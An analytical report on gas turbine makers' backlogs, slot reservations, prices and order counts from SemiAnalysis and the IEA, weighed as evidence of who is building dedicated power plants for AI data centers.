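# Heavy-duty gas turbine backlogs as evidence of power plants built for AI clusters

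## Heavy-duty gas turbines and how they are ordered

A heavy-duty gas turbine, also called a frame turbine, burns natural gas to drive an electric generator in a power station. The largest models produce roughly 300 to 600 megawatts (MW), and three companies build most of them: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Power, part of Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Since 2024 their order books have filled years ahead. By July 2026 GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) under contract and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Jaffe (2026) put Siemens Energy at 69 GW and Mitsubishi's large turbines at 35 GW.

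Part of this demand comes from AI clusters, large groups of AI chips networked at one site to train or run models. Turbine makers' order books may therefore contain evidence of who is building power plants for AI. The quality of that evidence depends first on what a buyer commits to when ordering a turbine, and on how much the maker needs to know about the customer and the site before taking payment.

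### Frame turbines, jet engines and piston engines

Every gas turbine runs on the same cycle. A compressor squeezes air, fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas expands through rows of blades that turn a shaft. The types differ mostly in size and origin. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted for use on the ground. The manufacturer extends the shaft, attaches a generator and feeds the engine from a tank or pipeline. Frame turbines come from power station engineering, where weight matters little. The turbine core alone weighs 300 to 500 tons, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). Smaller industrial turbines also began as stationary machines, and there is no clear line between them and the smallest frame turbines. A reciprocating engine has pistons, like a truck engine, instead of a turbine, and turns a generator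 directly.

The table combines figures from Pandey and colleagues with more recent size ranges from *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Both articles come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI infrastructure. The last column excludes the wait for a place in the factory's schedule, which is longer than the installation for most of these machines.

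| Machine | Output per unit | Cold start to full output | Installation after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty (frame) turbine | Roughly 400 MW for current large models | 30 minutes or more in combined cycle | About two years for a large combined-cycle plant |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 115 MW | 5 to 10 minutes | Usually 2 to 4 weeks |
| Industrial turbine | 5 to 50 MW | About 20 minutes | Weeks for truck-mounted units |
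| Medium-speed engine | 5 to 20 MW | About 10 minutes | Up to about 10 months |
| High-speed engine | 0.5 to 4.5 MW | About 10 minutes | Weeks for truck-mounted units |

In a combined-cycle plant, the type named in the first row, the hot exhaust of a gas turbine boils water, and the steam drives a second turbine with its own generator. A simple-cycle plant has no steam turbine and releases the exhaust heat. Pandey and colleagues put the gain in efficiency from combined cycle at 50 to 80%, and the best large plants turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A "1x1" plant has one gas turbine feeding one steam turbine, and a "2x1" has two gas turbines feeding one.

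The steam section that provides that efficiency starts slowly and takes long to build. A frame turbine on its own can start quickly. GE Vernova's 7F model reaches full output in 11 minutes, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Why GE Vernova's stock is power surging*. Luckow (2026) observes in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* that American developers in a hurry now favor simple-cycle plants and 1x1 combined cycles over bigger arrangements.

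Pandey and colleagues write that, until the AI boom, only utilities and independent power producers (companies that build plants and sell the electricity) had any reason to buy a turbine above 250 MW, because few factories or refineries could use so much power from one machine. A gigawatt-scale data center can use that much, so a turbine's size is now a less reliable sign of who is buying it.

### Why three companies dominate

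BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* puts the three makers at about 66% of the world's gas turbine manufacturing capacity, rising to roughly 70% by 2030. That figure covers 44 assembly plants, 26 manufacturers and turbines of every type, so it understates how concentrated the market for large machines is. The three have taken about 90% of heavy-duty turbine orders since 2015, according to research by the think tank IEEFA, reported by Argus Media. *Leading three manufacturers providing two-thirds of turbines for gas-fired power plants* (Martos, 2024) gives their share for plants under construction in August 2024 as two-thirds. The 90% figure is the most relevant to large AI power plants, but it describes past orders, and a fourth maker, Doosan Enerbility of South Korea, has since begun selling large turbines.

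The hardest parts to make are the blades and vanes of the hot section, just behind the flame, where the gas is hotter than the melting point of the metal. The blades survive because foundries cast each one as a single crystal of alloy, without the internal boundaries where hot metal tends to fail, and because fine holes in the surface let cooling air out. Pandey and colleagues name four firms that dominate Western production of these castings: Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. All four also supply makers of civilian and military jet engines. A turbine company that wants more castings has to persuade a much smaller supplier to invest, and these suppliers have seen turbine demand collapse twice since 2000.

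In the transcript of an investor interview, GE Vernova's *Bernstein 42nd Annual Strategic Decisions Conference* (2026), chief executive Scott Strazik says the company went to suppliers in the summer of 2024 and in many cases funded new furnaces for them, with the cost to be recouped over time through volume. A newcomer without a full order book would struggle to make the same offer.

The other advantage is the existing fleet. GE Vernova has more than 7,000 gas turbines in service, with a total capacity of 720 GW. Strazik says the company uses decades of data from its installed machines to match parts and repair crews to each machine's needs. Revenue from servicing these machines also funds the maintenance network. GE Vernova has $87 billion of service work under contract across all its businesses, including those outside gas. Someone planning to run a power plant for 20 years has good reason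 to buy from a company that has seen the same model age elsewhere and keeps parts for it.

### From inquiry to service contract

A purchase begins with an inquiry, when the maker needs to know only the output the customer wants, the year, and the region. The region matters because a frame turbine for a 60-hertz grid like North America's spins faster than one for Europe's 50-hertz grid. Strazik says customers also lay out several years of planned projects, often "many, many more projects than they're securing equipment for", because they expect some to fail. The maker therefore sees both the possible sites and the customer's own guess at how many will go ahead.

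The next step is a slot reservation agreement, in which the customer pays to hold a place in the factory's schedule. Maxim Power Corp. (2026), a Canadian company, announced one in February. The agreement reserves a manufacturing slot at GE Vernova for one 7HA.02 turbine and its generator, with a target delivery by 2030. Maxim owes a non-refundable deposit, but the two companies have not yet agreed on a sale and have committed only to negotiate a definitive sales contract in good faith.

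Buyers and turbine makers rarely publish their slot reservation agreements. One draft, Maritime Electric's *Slot Reservation Agreement*, is on the website of the utility regulator in Prince Edward Island, Canada, with some terms blacked out. It covers two 50 MW aeroderivative units from ProEnergy, a smaller American supplier, so the big three may well use different terms for a frame turbine. The buyer pays within two business days, and the payment counts toward the eventual price. A definitive contract must replace the reservation by June 15, 2026. If none does, the seller keeps the payment and the buyer also owes a cancellation fee, which a bank guarantees in advance by letter of credit. The terms are confidential, and neither side may transfer the agreement without the other's consent. While the agreement lasts, the buyer may not shop for rival turbines. The seller does not guarantee a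 delivery date until the definitive contract.

At this point the seller needs mostly technical information. The draft specifies the fuels (natural gas and diesel), the range of air temperatures the units must handle (−32°C to 43°C) and the emissions equipment. It also identifies the buyer, and the letter of credit shows whether a bank considers the buyer creditworthy. The draft has no address for the plant and no line for who will use the electricity. The users are easy to infer when the buyer is an island utility, but a developer that hopes to sign up a data center tenant later could complete the same form.

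The definitive contract turns the reservation into a firm order. Price, payment dates and delivery obligations become binding, and the design has to suit a specific site. ProEnergy's draft, for instance, covers local codes and standards only if the parties write them in. The maker also needs to know how the plant will run. A turbine on the public grid helps the other generators keep frequency steady, while one that serves an isolated AI cluster must follow the cluster's rapid load swings without grid support, using batteries or flywheels to help. Public announcements of firm orders are often specific too. When GE Vernova announced six 7HA.03 turbines and two smaller ones for Saudi Arabia, it named both plants, Taiba 1 and Qassim 1.

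The customer typically pays in installments while the factory machines the large castings and forgings and assembles the turbine. Makers historically took orders about 20 months before shipment, according to Pandey and colleagues; the wait is now several years. The core must travel on special barges, rail cars or trailers, so someone has to survey a route to the site beforehand. Under ProEnergy's terms, the buyer does this, takes over cost and risk at the factory gate, and pays for storage after a 14-day grace period if, for example, the foundation isn't ready.

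Many schedules now slip at installation. The turbine sits on a concrete pedestal, and a construction contractor has to commit to having the pedestal ready. Strazik says that in early 2026 customers took slots for 2030 while some for 2029 were still free, mainly because no contractor would commit to the earlier date. The delivery year is therefore an unreliable guide to when a customer wanted power. Plants also start producing power well after their turbines are delivered. One of GE Vernova's Japanese customers is planning for shipments in 2030 and 2031 and expects to commission the plants in 2033.

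Before the plant can generate power, the owner also needs an air permit, a gas supply and a trained crew, and having a turbine doesn't guarantee any of these. Once the plant runs, a long-term service agreement usually covers inspections and replacement parts. For the Saudi plants it lasts 21 years. By this stage the maker knows a lot about the customer, including how many hours each machine runs, which largely determines the value of the service. Of the 720 GW in GE Vernova's fleet, only about 200 GW runs nearly every day. Much of the rest runs mainly in seasons of peak electricity demand.

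The maker learns more as the purchase proceeds, so it matters at which stage a gigawatt enters the published totals. Firm backlog covers turbines that customers have ordered but the maker has not yet delivered, and it excludes reservations. GE Vernova adds the two together as "gigawatts under contract", and reservations made up about half of its total in December 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025).

GreenTech Lead's *GE Vernova 2025 Results Show Strong Order Growth, Expanding Backlog* reports how orders and reservations changed in the last quarter of 2025. Customers reserved 21 GW of new slots and placed 3 GW of firm orders without a reservation. Another 8 GW moved from reservation to firm order, and the factories shipped 3 GW. Firm backlog rose from 33 to 40 GW and reservations from 29 to 43 GW (the sums are off by 1 GW because of rounding). GE Vernova's own results combine the two, and that total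 rose from 62 to 83 GW. The 8 GW of conversions did not change the total, although conversion is when a customer commits to buying the machine.

Other statistics leave out reservations. According to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Gas Turbine Market Report*, the consultant Mark Axford estimated that reported orders for 2024 omitted 30 GW of reservations, which would bring the true total above 80 GW. Accurate totals for the same year can therefore differ by more than a third, depending on whether they include reservations.

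### Dedicated generation and the meter

A turbine order does not show how the finished plant will connect to its customer. Equipment is usually classified by which side of the utility's meter it is on. The meter sits where a project's wires meet the public grid, and equipment on the project's side is "behind the meter". The industry uses that phrase loosely, so Holbrook and colleagues sort data centers by what the grid connection allows.

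A grid-supplied data center takes its power from the public network and keeps generators on site only as backup. In a grid-parallel arrangement, both local generation and the grid can supply the data center, and their shares vary widely. A 1,000 MW data center might have a 250 MW plant and permission to import the full 1,000 MW, so the plant only reduces the amount of power it buys from the grid. Or it might have a 1,200 MW plant and permission to import 250 MW. If that plant fails completely while the data center is at full load, the operator has to find 750 MW elsewhere or switch off that much equipment.

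An export-only site may sell surplus electricity to the grid but may not draw from it. Its power plant is still connected to the grid, so the other generators help keep its supply steady. An off-grid site has no working grid connection. In the last three arrangements, all or part of the data center's own supply is behind the meter. A site can also switch arrangements. For example, xAI started its Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis on turbines it had brought in, and planned to use them as backup once the utility connected the site.

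Dedicated generation means a power plant built mainly to serve one data center or campus, whether or not the plant also connects to the grid. It overlaps with behind-the-meter power, but either can exist without the other. In Freestone County, Texas, regulators approved an arrangement in May 2026 between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center. When such a deal uses a plant that already served the grid, the data center gets behind-the-meter power and nobody orders a new turbine. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building combined-cycle plants that will power Meta's Hyperion campus over the public grid. If they run mainly for Hyperion, they are dedicated generation, but they are not behind the meter, and a utility is buying the turbines.

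### How many turbines a one-gigawatt cluster needs

The size of an AI cluster usually refers to its computing equipment, and the power plant has to be considerably larger. A rough calculation for an off-grid site with frame turbines needs four assumptions:

- The computing equipment draws 1,000 MW at its peak.
- Cooling and other overhead raise the peak by a factor of 1.4. Pandey and colleagues give 1.4 to 1.5 as typical provision in Texas, most of it for cooling.
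- Each turbine delivers 380 MW in simple cycle.
- The operator keeps one spare, so that the cluster can run at full load when a turbine fails or is down for maintenance.

The site's peak demand is then 1,000 × 1.4 = 1,400 MW. Dividing by 380 MW per turbine gives 3.7, so the cluster needs four turbines running, or five with the spare. The five have a combined capacity of 1,900 MW, nearly twice what the computing equipment draws.

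The number of turbines is not very sensitive to the overhead, since four running turbines cover any factor from 1.14 to 1.52. Heat matters more, because turbines lose output in hot air. The units in Maritime Electric's draft drop from 50.4 MW at 15°C to 46.3 MW at 32°C, about 8%. If a frame turbine lost the same share, four would supply 1,397 MW, just short of the requirement. A fifth would have to run, and the spare would bring the total to six. Combined cycle reduces the number of gas turbines needed. If a steam turbine adds 50% to each gas turbine's output, a 1x1 unit supplies 570 MW. Three units then cover the load, and the spare brings the order to four gas turbines.

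The spare turbine is costly because its 380 MW equals 27% of the site's peak demand, whereas an operator using small engines can buy reserve capacity a few megawatts at a time. A campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computing equipment uses more than five hundred 4.25 MW engines. Its planned capacity is 2.3 GW, or 1.6 times the computing load, compared with 1.9 times in the example. An operator with a full-sized grid connection for backup could drop the spare turbine and order four.

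## The order books of the three makers, 2024 to 2026

When General Electric spun off GE Vernova in 2024, the new company had $116 billion of equipment and service work under contract. By March 2026 it had $163 billion, according to its first-quarter earnings call (GE Vernova (2026)). Those totals also cover wind turbines and grid equipment, and more than half of the 2026 figure is for servicing machines, so gigawatts are a better measure of demand for gas turbines.

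| Maker | End of | Firm backlog | Reservations | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | June 2025 | – | – | 55 GW | All gas turbines, ordered or reserved |
| GE Vernova | September 2025 | 33 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW | Same |
| GE Vernova | December 2025 | 40 GW | 43 GW | 83 GW | Same |
| GE Vernova | March 2026 | 44 GW | 56 GW | 100 GW | Same |
| GE Vernova | June 2026 | 53 GW | 63 GW | 116 GW | Same |
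| GE Vernova | September 2026 | – | – | 122 to 124 GW (estimate) | Same |
| Siemens Energy | June 2026 | – | – | 69 GW | "Backlog", which may or may not include reservations |
| Mitsubishi | June 2026 | – | – | 35 GW | Back orders for large frame turbines, with the same uncertainty |

The totals for June and September 2025 come from GE Vernova's third-quarter press release (2025), and the 2025 splits come from GreenTech Lead. The two figures from the other makers date from August 2026, when Jaffe and Penrod (*Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026) covered their results.

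### GE Vernova's orders and reservations

GE Vernova's total of firm backlog and reservations more than doubled in the year to June 2026. Most of the growth after September 2025 came from reservations, which rose by 34 GW, while firm backlog rose by 20 GW.

GE Vernova repeatedly underestimated how fast the total would rise. According to Utility Dive (2025), Strazik said in October 2025 that it should approach 70 GW by December. By early December the forecast was 80 GW, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* (2025), and the total at the end of the year was 83 GW. In April 2026 the company expected to sign 10 to 15 GW in the second quarter and to finish the year with at least 110 GW. It signed 20 GW that quarter and passed 110 GW by the end of June.

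These misses show how quickly the total can change, but they don't prove that demand surprised anyone, because executives have reasons to set targets they can beat. Most new agreements are reservations, so 20 GW of signings in three months does not mean that customers found sites for 20 GW of new power plants.

On the second-quarter call in July (GE Vernova, 2026), Strazik said he expected customers to convert many reservations in the second half of the year, which would leave firm backlog larger than reservations. He also raised the forecast for the year-end total to at least 125 GW. Firm backlog would then have to reach about 63 GW. The factories would also ship perhaps 6 to 10 GW in those six months, so customers would have to place 16 to 20 GW of firm orders. They placed about 12 GW in the second quarter alone, so they could meet the forecast without ordering faster.

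The 116 GW is spread across about 100 customers in 26 countries, and GE Vernova attributes about 20% of it to data centers. The average customer therefore has more than 1 GW under contract, or about three large turbines. More than half of the capacity comes from HA-class turbines, GE Vernova's largest and most efficient models, which the company expects customers to run around the clock.

### Checking the totals

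Anyone can check a maker's total against the changes it reports for the quarter:

**New total = old total + signings − shipments − cancellations**

Signings are new reservations plus firm orders from customers who had no reservation. They exclude conversions of reservations into orders, because these leave the total unchanged. Cancellations have to include expired reservations and reductions in the size of orders.

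GE Vernova started the second quarter of 2026 with 100 GW in its order book, signed another 20 GW and shipped 3 GW. Without cancellations it should have finished with 117 GW, but it reported 116 GW.

The missing gigawatt may reflect cancellations or only rounding. The company gives all four figures in whole gigawatts, so each could be off by as much as 0.5 GW, and together the errors could add up to 2 GW. The published figures are therefore consistent with cancellations of anywhere from zero to just under 3 GW in the quarter. The upper end is roughly seven 400 MW turbines, or about as much capacity as the factories shipped.

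The calculation also works separately for orders and reservations. Customers converted 10 GW of reservations during the quarter, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). If nobody canceled:

- Firm backlog: 44 + 10 converted − 3 shipped = 51 GW. The company reported 53 GW, so customers without a reservation ordered about 2 GW.
- Reservations: 56 − 10 converted = 46 GW. The company reported 63 GW, so customers made about 17 GW of new reservations.

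These add up to 19 GW of signings, against the 20 GW reported, which is the same 1 GW gap. Rounding doesn't affect the main result. Most of GE Vernova's signings that quarter were reservations, and about 10 of the 12 GW of firm orders came from customers who already held a slot. A firm order announced in 2026 therefore often follows from a decision the customer made earlier, when it reserved the slot.

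GE Vernova reported shipping 25 turbines in the first quarter but did not give their capacity in gigawatts. The total rose from 83 to 100 GW on 21 GW of signings, so shipments and cancellations together removed 4 GW. In the second quarter the company shipped 29 turbines totaling 3 GW, or about 100 MW each. If the mix was similar in the first quarter, the 25 turbines account for 2.6 GW, and the remaining 1.4 GW is within the rounding error.

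A longer period might reveal cancellations, which were large after the American turbine boom of 2000. Between September 2025 and June 2026 GE Vernova signed 65 GW, but its total rose by only 54 GW. Shipments, including an estimate for the first quarter, account for about 8.6 GW of the 11 GW difference. That leaves 2.4 GW, with a rounding error of up to 4 GW because the longer period adds more figures to the sum. At most, customers canceled about 6 GW, or a tenth of what they signed. The figures rule out mass cancellations in those nine months, but not the loss of a dozen large turbines.

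### The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026

GE Vernova published its third-quarter results on October 28, 2026. The gigawatt figures are second-hand, from ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian article that cites the trade site Datacenter Dynamics. It reports 52 GW of signings since January and a new forecast of at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year.

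Customers had signed 41 GW in the first half, so the third quarter added only about 11 GW, roughly half the pace of the previous two quarters. The headline of *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026) also describes gas turbine orders as slowing. The table's estimate of 122 to 124 GW is 116 GW plus 11 GW of signings, minus 3 to 5 GW of shipments. To reach 130 GW by December, the company needs about as many signings in the fourth quarter as in the third.

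Orders did not slow in dollar terms. GE Vernova's company-wide orders rose from $24.2 billion in the second quarter to $29.3 billion in the third, and its total backlog reached $197 billion, according to *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026). Conversions could explain much of the difference between the dollar and gigawatt figures, because a conversion adds the turbine's price to the former but adds no gigawatts.

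The equipment backlog supports that explanation. It grew by about $16 billion in the quarter, from $88 billion to $104 billion. Electrification, the division that sells grid equipment, accounts for only about $1 billion of the increase. Most of the rest is probably gas turbines, although the company also sells wind turbines and nuclear equipment.

Customers may also be signing less because the remaining slots are so far off. Someone who needs power in 2029 gains little from a turbine that leaves the factory in 2031. A slowdown in signings could come from a shortage of useful slots, weaker demand, or both, and one quarter of data isn't enough to tell which.

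### Factory capacity and sold-out dates

GE Vernova's gas turbine factories reached a production rate of 20 GW a year in mid-2026, after the company installed more than 280 new machines. It plans to reach 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. Energy Central reports that the expansion to 24 GW is split between factories in France and South Carolina. To reach 30 GW, Strazik plans to add machinery inside existing factories, and he says customers' down payments cover the cost.

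The 20 GW is a production rate, and deliveries have been lower. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in the second quarter, an annual rate of 12 GW. At that pace, the 116 GW under contract would take almost ten years to deliver, compared with less than six at 20 GW a year. The company's delivery dates therefore depend on an expansion that had only begun to increase shipments by June.

In July Strazik expected to end 2026 "mostly sold out through '30", with more than half of the slots for 2031 also taken. If the factories run at the planned rates and fill orders in sequence, they would produce 10 GW in the second half of 2026, 20 GW in 2027 and 24 GW in 2028, or 54 GW in total. The firm backlog in June was 53 GW, so firm orders would keep the factories busy until about the end of 2028. Customers with reservations would hold nearly everything sold after that.

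The real schedule is less orderly, since some customers with firm orders want late delivery and some reservations are for early slots. Still, most of the capacity described as "sold out" for the later years is held by reservations rather than firm orders.

The forecast of 125 GW for the end of the year fits the same schedule. If capacity stays at 20 GW in 2027, rises to 24 GW in 2028 and 2029, and reaches 30 GW in 2030, the factories will produce 98 GW over the four years. That would leave 27 GW for 2031, most of that year's output. A steadier expansion would leave somewhat less.

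According to Penrod, Siemens Energy quoted a wait of three years or more in August 2026, so its earliest deliveries would be in about 2029. It was also expanding its factories. ServerNews notes that Mitsubishi was upgrading its turbine production. The wait also depends on how many slots customers have reserved and how much the maker plans to expand, so neither a wait in years nor a backlog in gigawatts shows a maker's capacity.

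### Prices

GE Vernova measures its turbine prices in dollars per kilowatt of capacity. In April 2026 it expected prices on orders from the first half of the year to be 10 to 20 points higher than on orders from the fourth quarter of 2025. The increase was more than 20%.

Part of that increase in dollars per kilowatt comes from what customers bought rather than from higher prices for the same turbines. In the second quarter they ordered a larger share of aeroderivatives, which cost more per kilowatt than frame turbines, and more of the extra equipment for combined-cycle plants. Strazik expected an increase nearer the top of the original range in the second half, because so many of the reservations awaiting conversion carry higher prices.

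By October the company expected its average price for 2026 to be nearly 50% higher than in 2025, according to ServerNews. This is compatible with an increase of a little over 20% since the fourth quarter, because prices were already rising during 2025. Together, the two figures imply that fourth-quarter prices were about 25% above the 2025 average (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

Prices in new orders also lag behind the market. Strazik attributed the increase in the first half to conversions of "higher-priced" reservations, so some of the price had been set when the customer reserved. Prices in late-2026 orders will partly reflect what customers were willing to pay months or quarters earlier. Rising prices also give customers a reason to reserve early, perhaps before they have chosen a site.

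### Why the three totals cannot simply be added

The June 2026 figures add up to 116 + 69 + 35 = 220 GW. This total has little meaning, mainly because one maker's figure may include reservations and the others only firm orders.

Jaffe writes of growing backlogs at all three makers, but a "backlog" can include reservations as well as orders. Turbomachinery Magazine calls GE Vernova's 116 GW a backlog, although 63 GW of it is reservations. Siemens Energy's 69 GW is also called a backlog, and it could be orders alone or orders plus reservations.

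Which company has more turbines on firm order depends on whether Siemens Energy's 69 GW includes reservations. If it doesn't, Siemens Energy is ahead of GE Vernova, which had 53 GW. It also took more firm orders in the quarter to June, 15 GW against about 12 GW. If the 69 GW does include reservations, it should be compared with GE Vernova's 116 GW, which also includes them, and GE Vernova is far ahead. Without GE Vernova's reservations, the three makers' total is 157 GW, which is a total of firm orders only if the other two companies' figures also exclude reservations.

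The makers also start their financial years in different months, GE Vernova in January, Mitsubishi in April and Siemens Energy in October. Jaffe places all three results in "the third quarter of 2026", but April to June is the third quarter only for Siemens Energy. It is GE Vernova's second quarter and Mitsubishi's first. The balances in the table can still be compared, since they all date from the end of June. Annual orders are harder to compare. GE Vernova signed about 76 GW from October 2025 through September 2026, which is Siemens Energy's financial year, but its total for calendar 2026 will be about 63 GW if the fourth quarter matches the third.

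Mitsubishi's 35 GW covers only large frame turbines, whereas GE Vernova's total includes aeroderivatives. In the second quarter GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivatives and 52 heavy-duty turbines. Aeroderivatives were more than half of the units, but at an assumed 30 to 50 MW each, they come to between 1.8 and 3.1 GW, or roughly 15 to 25% of the 12 GW of firm orders.

The 52 heavy-duty turbines would then average less than 200 MW, well below the 300 to 600 MW of the largest models. Many must be smaller frame turbines, so even a count of heavy-duty orders is weak evidence of how many of the largest models customers bought. The quarter's mix also can't be applied to the whole 116 GW, because aeroderivatives made up an unusually large share of these orders. Siemens Energy also sells smaller industrial turbines, and its 69 GW may include some of them.

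Even if the three makers defined their totals in the same way, adding them together could count some projects twice. A developer worried about delivery might reserve slots with two makers for one plant and expect to give one up. The sum would include both slots, though at most one would supply the plant. It would also miss plants that use turbines from other manufacturers, such as Doosan.

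## The case that turbine orders reveal who is building power for AI

The makers' totals mix too many customers and machines to show who is building power plants for AI. Individual orders are better evidence, and the first reason is how much an order costs.

### Why a turbine order is hard to fake

A developer can produce most early signs of a data center, such as a grid connection request, a permit application or a press release, without having a tenant or the money to build. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *World Energy Investment 2026* that developers have asked the Texas grid operator to connect 180 GW of data centers. That is twice the capacity of all the world's existing hyperscale and rented data centers, and some of the requests are speculative.

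Permits can be cheap and quick to obtain. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW plant in Texas obtained an air permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. At another campus, Nexus Hubbard, the pending permit covers 5,230 MW of generators, but the gas contract would fuel only about 750 MW. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor (2026), which tracks proposed gas plants, calls it "nearly impossible" to guess which proposals have a real chance. She adds that the projects that overcome the obstacles are "paying top dollar for turbines".

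Economists call an expensive action of this kind a costly signal. It separates real projects from pretended ones when two conditions hold:

**gain from a false signal < cost of the signal < gain from a true signal**

A company with a real AI project and chips on the way will pay almost any deposit to get power sooner, because the project earns so much once it is running. Holbrook and colleagues put the power plant for an off-grid data center with 1 GW of computing equipment at about $5 billion. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimates that the data center itself costs about $50 billion and that a leading AI company can earn more than $100 billion a year from it. At that rate, revenue covers the price of the power plant in less than three weeks.

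A developer with no tenant has much less to gain from ordering several large turbines, and can lose a non-refundable deposit on them. The first point is the weaker one, since a speculator who can resell a manufacturing slot at a profit may not need a project.

The size of a turbine order also narrows the possible explanations for it. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) looked for American industrial sites large enough to hide a big AI cluster behind their own electricity use. Excluding data centers and cryptocurrency mines, only about fifty sites average 150 MW or more, and all belong to well-documented industries, such as oil refining, steel, metal smelting and semiconductors. If a company outside those industries orders a gigawatt of turbines for its own use, the obvious explanation is a data center, and the main alternative is cryptocurrency mining.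 Some individual American mines are as large as 500 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. This reasoning doesn't apply to utilities, which can always attribute an order to demand from their other customers.

Finally, turbine orders come early. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) puts the wait for a gas turbine at three to four years. Satellite images can't show a power plant until construction starts, and by then the turbine maker may have known the buyer for years. Three companies take about 90% of heavy-duty orders, so an investigator would also have few companies to ask.

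### SemiAnalysis's count of 75 GW

SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, has made the most ambitious attempt to use orders to identify who is building power for AI. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues reported that the firm was tracking 75 GW of binding orders for equipment to power AI data centers from behind the meter. Customers had placed about 20 GW of those orders in the second quarter of 2026.

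SemiAnalysis assigns each order to a project and tracks the capacity, orders and deliveries of more than 30 manufacturers each quarter. It counts 22 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. The total covers turbines of all sizes, piston engines and fuel cells. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, account for about 3.8 GW, or 5% of the total. Recent orders have moved sharply toward piston engines.

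The 75 GW is therefore not a count of heavy-duty turbines, so subtracting it from the three makers' backlogs would not show how much other customers have bought. GE Vernova estimates that data centers account for about 20% of its 116 GW, or only about 23 GW, including reservations. If both figures are right, most of the 75 GW is with other manufacturers or with GE Vernova customers that the company doesn't classify as data centers.

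SemiAnalysis counts only binding orders. It leaves out what it describes as hundreds of gigawatts of speculative announcements, and should also leave out slot reservations. It also excludes plants that serve a data center over the public grid, even when a utility builds them mainly for one campus, as Entergy may be doing for Meta in Louisiana. The total could therefore be accurate and still miss a good deal of the generating capacity built mainly for particular data centers.

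Data centers that rely on on-site gas have to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than they need, according to an IEA estimate reported by Energy Central. The 75 GW of equipment could therefore serve 44 to 58 GW of demand, including cooling. Very little of it is running. SemiAnalysis expects about 3 GW of American computing capacity to have behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026, and satellite tracking described in the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* shows that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage.

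The IEA's forecast is also far lower than SemiAnalysis's total of 75 GW. According to Energy Central, the IEA expects American data centers to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030. Some of the gap exists because the IEA had published its estimate by April 20, early in the busy second quarter, and was forecasting American plants in operation, while SemiAnalysis counted equipment on order. Both figures could be right if much of that equipment starts up after 2030, goes abroad or never runs.

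Non-subscribers can check only part of the count, because SemiAnalysis sells the project list. The projects that Holbrook and colleagues name publicly total roughly 15 to 20 GW, about a quarter of the count, and some of them may overlap. Anyone can look for air permits, gas contracts and photographs for these projects. For the rest, non-subscribers can't see which data center an order belongs to or what evidence shows that the order is binding.

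It is also unclear how SemiAnalysis counts orders from projects that fail. Holbrook and colleagues write that firm orders from failed projects are now being resold. If SemiAnalysis keeps such an order in its count until someone else buys the turbine, its total is too high in the meantime. If it then records the resale as a new order, it counts the same turbine twice. SemiAnalysis may well have rules for this, but it has a commercial interest in a large and growing market for the data it sells. Subscribers who know the industry could spot mistakes, but they have little reason to publish them.

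### The IEA's investment figures

The IEA's figures come from a different source and cover fewer kinds of machine. The agency normally dates a final investment decision to when a project reaches financial close or begins construction. For gas plants, however, *World Energy Investment 2026* uses turbine orders, so the agency's headline figures for new gas plants depend on the assumption that an order is a commitment to build. The orders come from a McCoy dataset that covers gas and steam turbines of 10 MW or more and leaves out piston engines, fuel cells and smaller turbines.

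Worldwide gas turbine orders reached 130 GW in 2025, up 60% from 2024 and the most in 25 years. In the United States, orders for on-site power at data centers were worth nearly $14 billion that year, or 21% of turbine orders (apparently US orders only). These data center orders totaled $24 billion over the five quarters to March 2026, and the IEA could not identify the country for another $4 billion of data center orders.

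Subtracting the 2025 figure leaves about $10 billion for the first quarter of 2026, more than two-thirds of what data centers committed in all of 2025. In that quarter, more turbine investment went to American data centers' own plants than to the country's grid-connected plants. Gabbatiss (2026) points out in *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* that since the start of 2025 these data centers have committed more to new gas turbines than any country except the United States.

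Roughly a fifth of turbine investment in 2025 was for data centers' own plants. By early 2026 the share was more than half, so an American order with no stated use is now stronger evidence of a data center plant than it was in 2025.

The IEA doesn't give the capacity of these orders, so comparing them with SemiAnalysis's count requires assuming a cost per gigawatt. At $1 billion to $3 billion per gigawatt of generating capacity, the full $28 billion would pay for 9 to 28 GW. SemiAnalysis's total at the end of March was at most 55 GW (the 75 GW minus the second quarter's 20 GW). Even the top of the IEA range is about half of that.

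Engines, fuel cells and orders from before 2025 probably make up much of the difference. Some turbines may also be missing because McCoy's records don't link them to a data center. The IEA says that technology companies hide their locations from competitors, and that some orders with no stated location are probably theirs. The IEA's figures are better read as a minimum for turbines than as a full count of AI power equipment.

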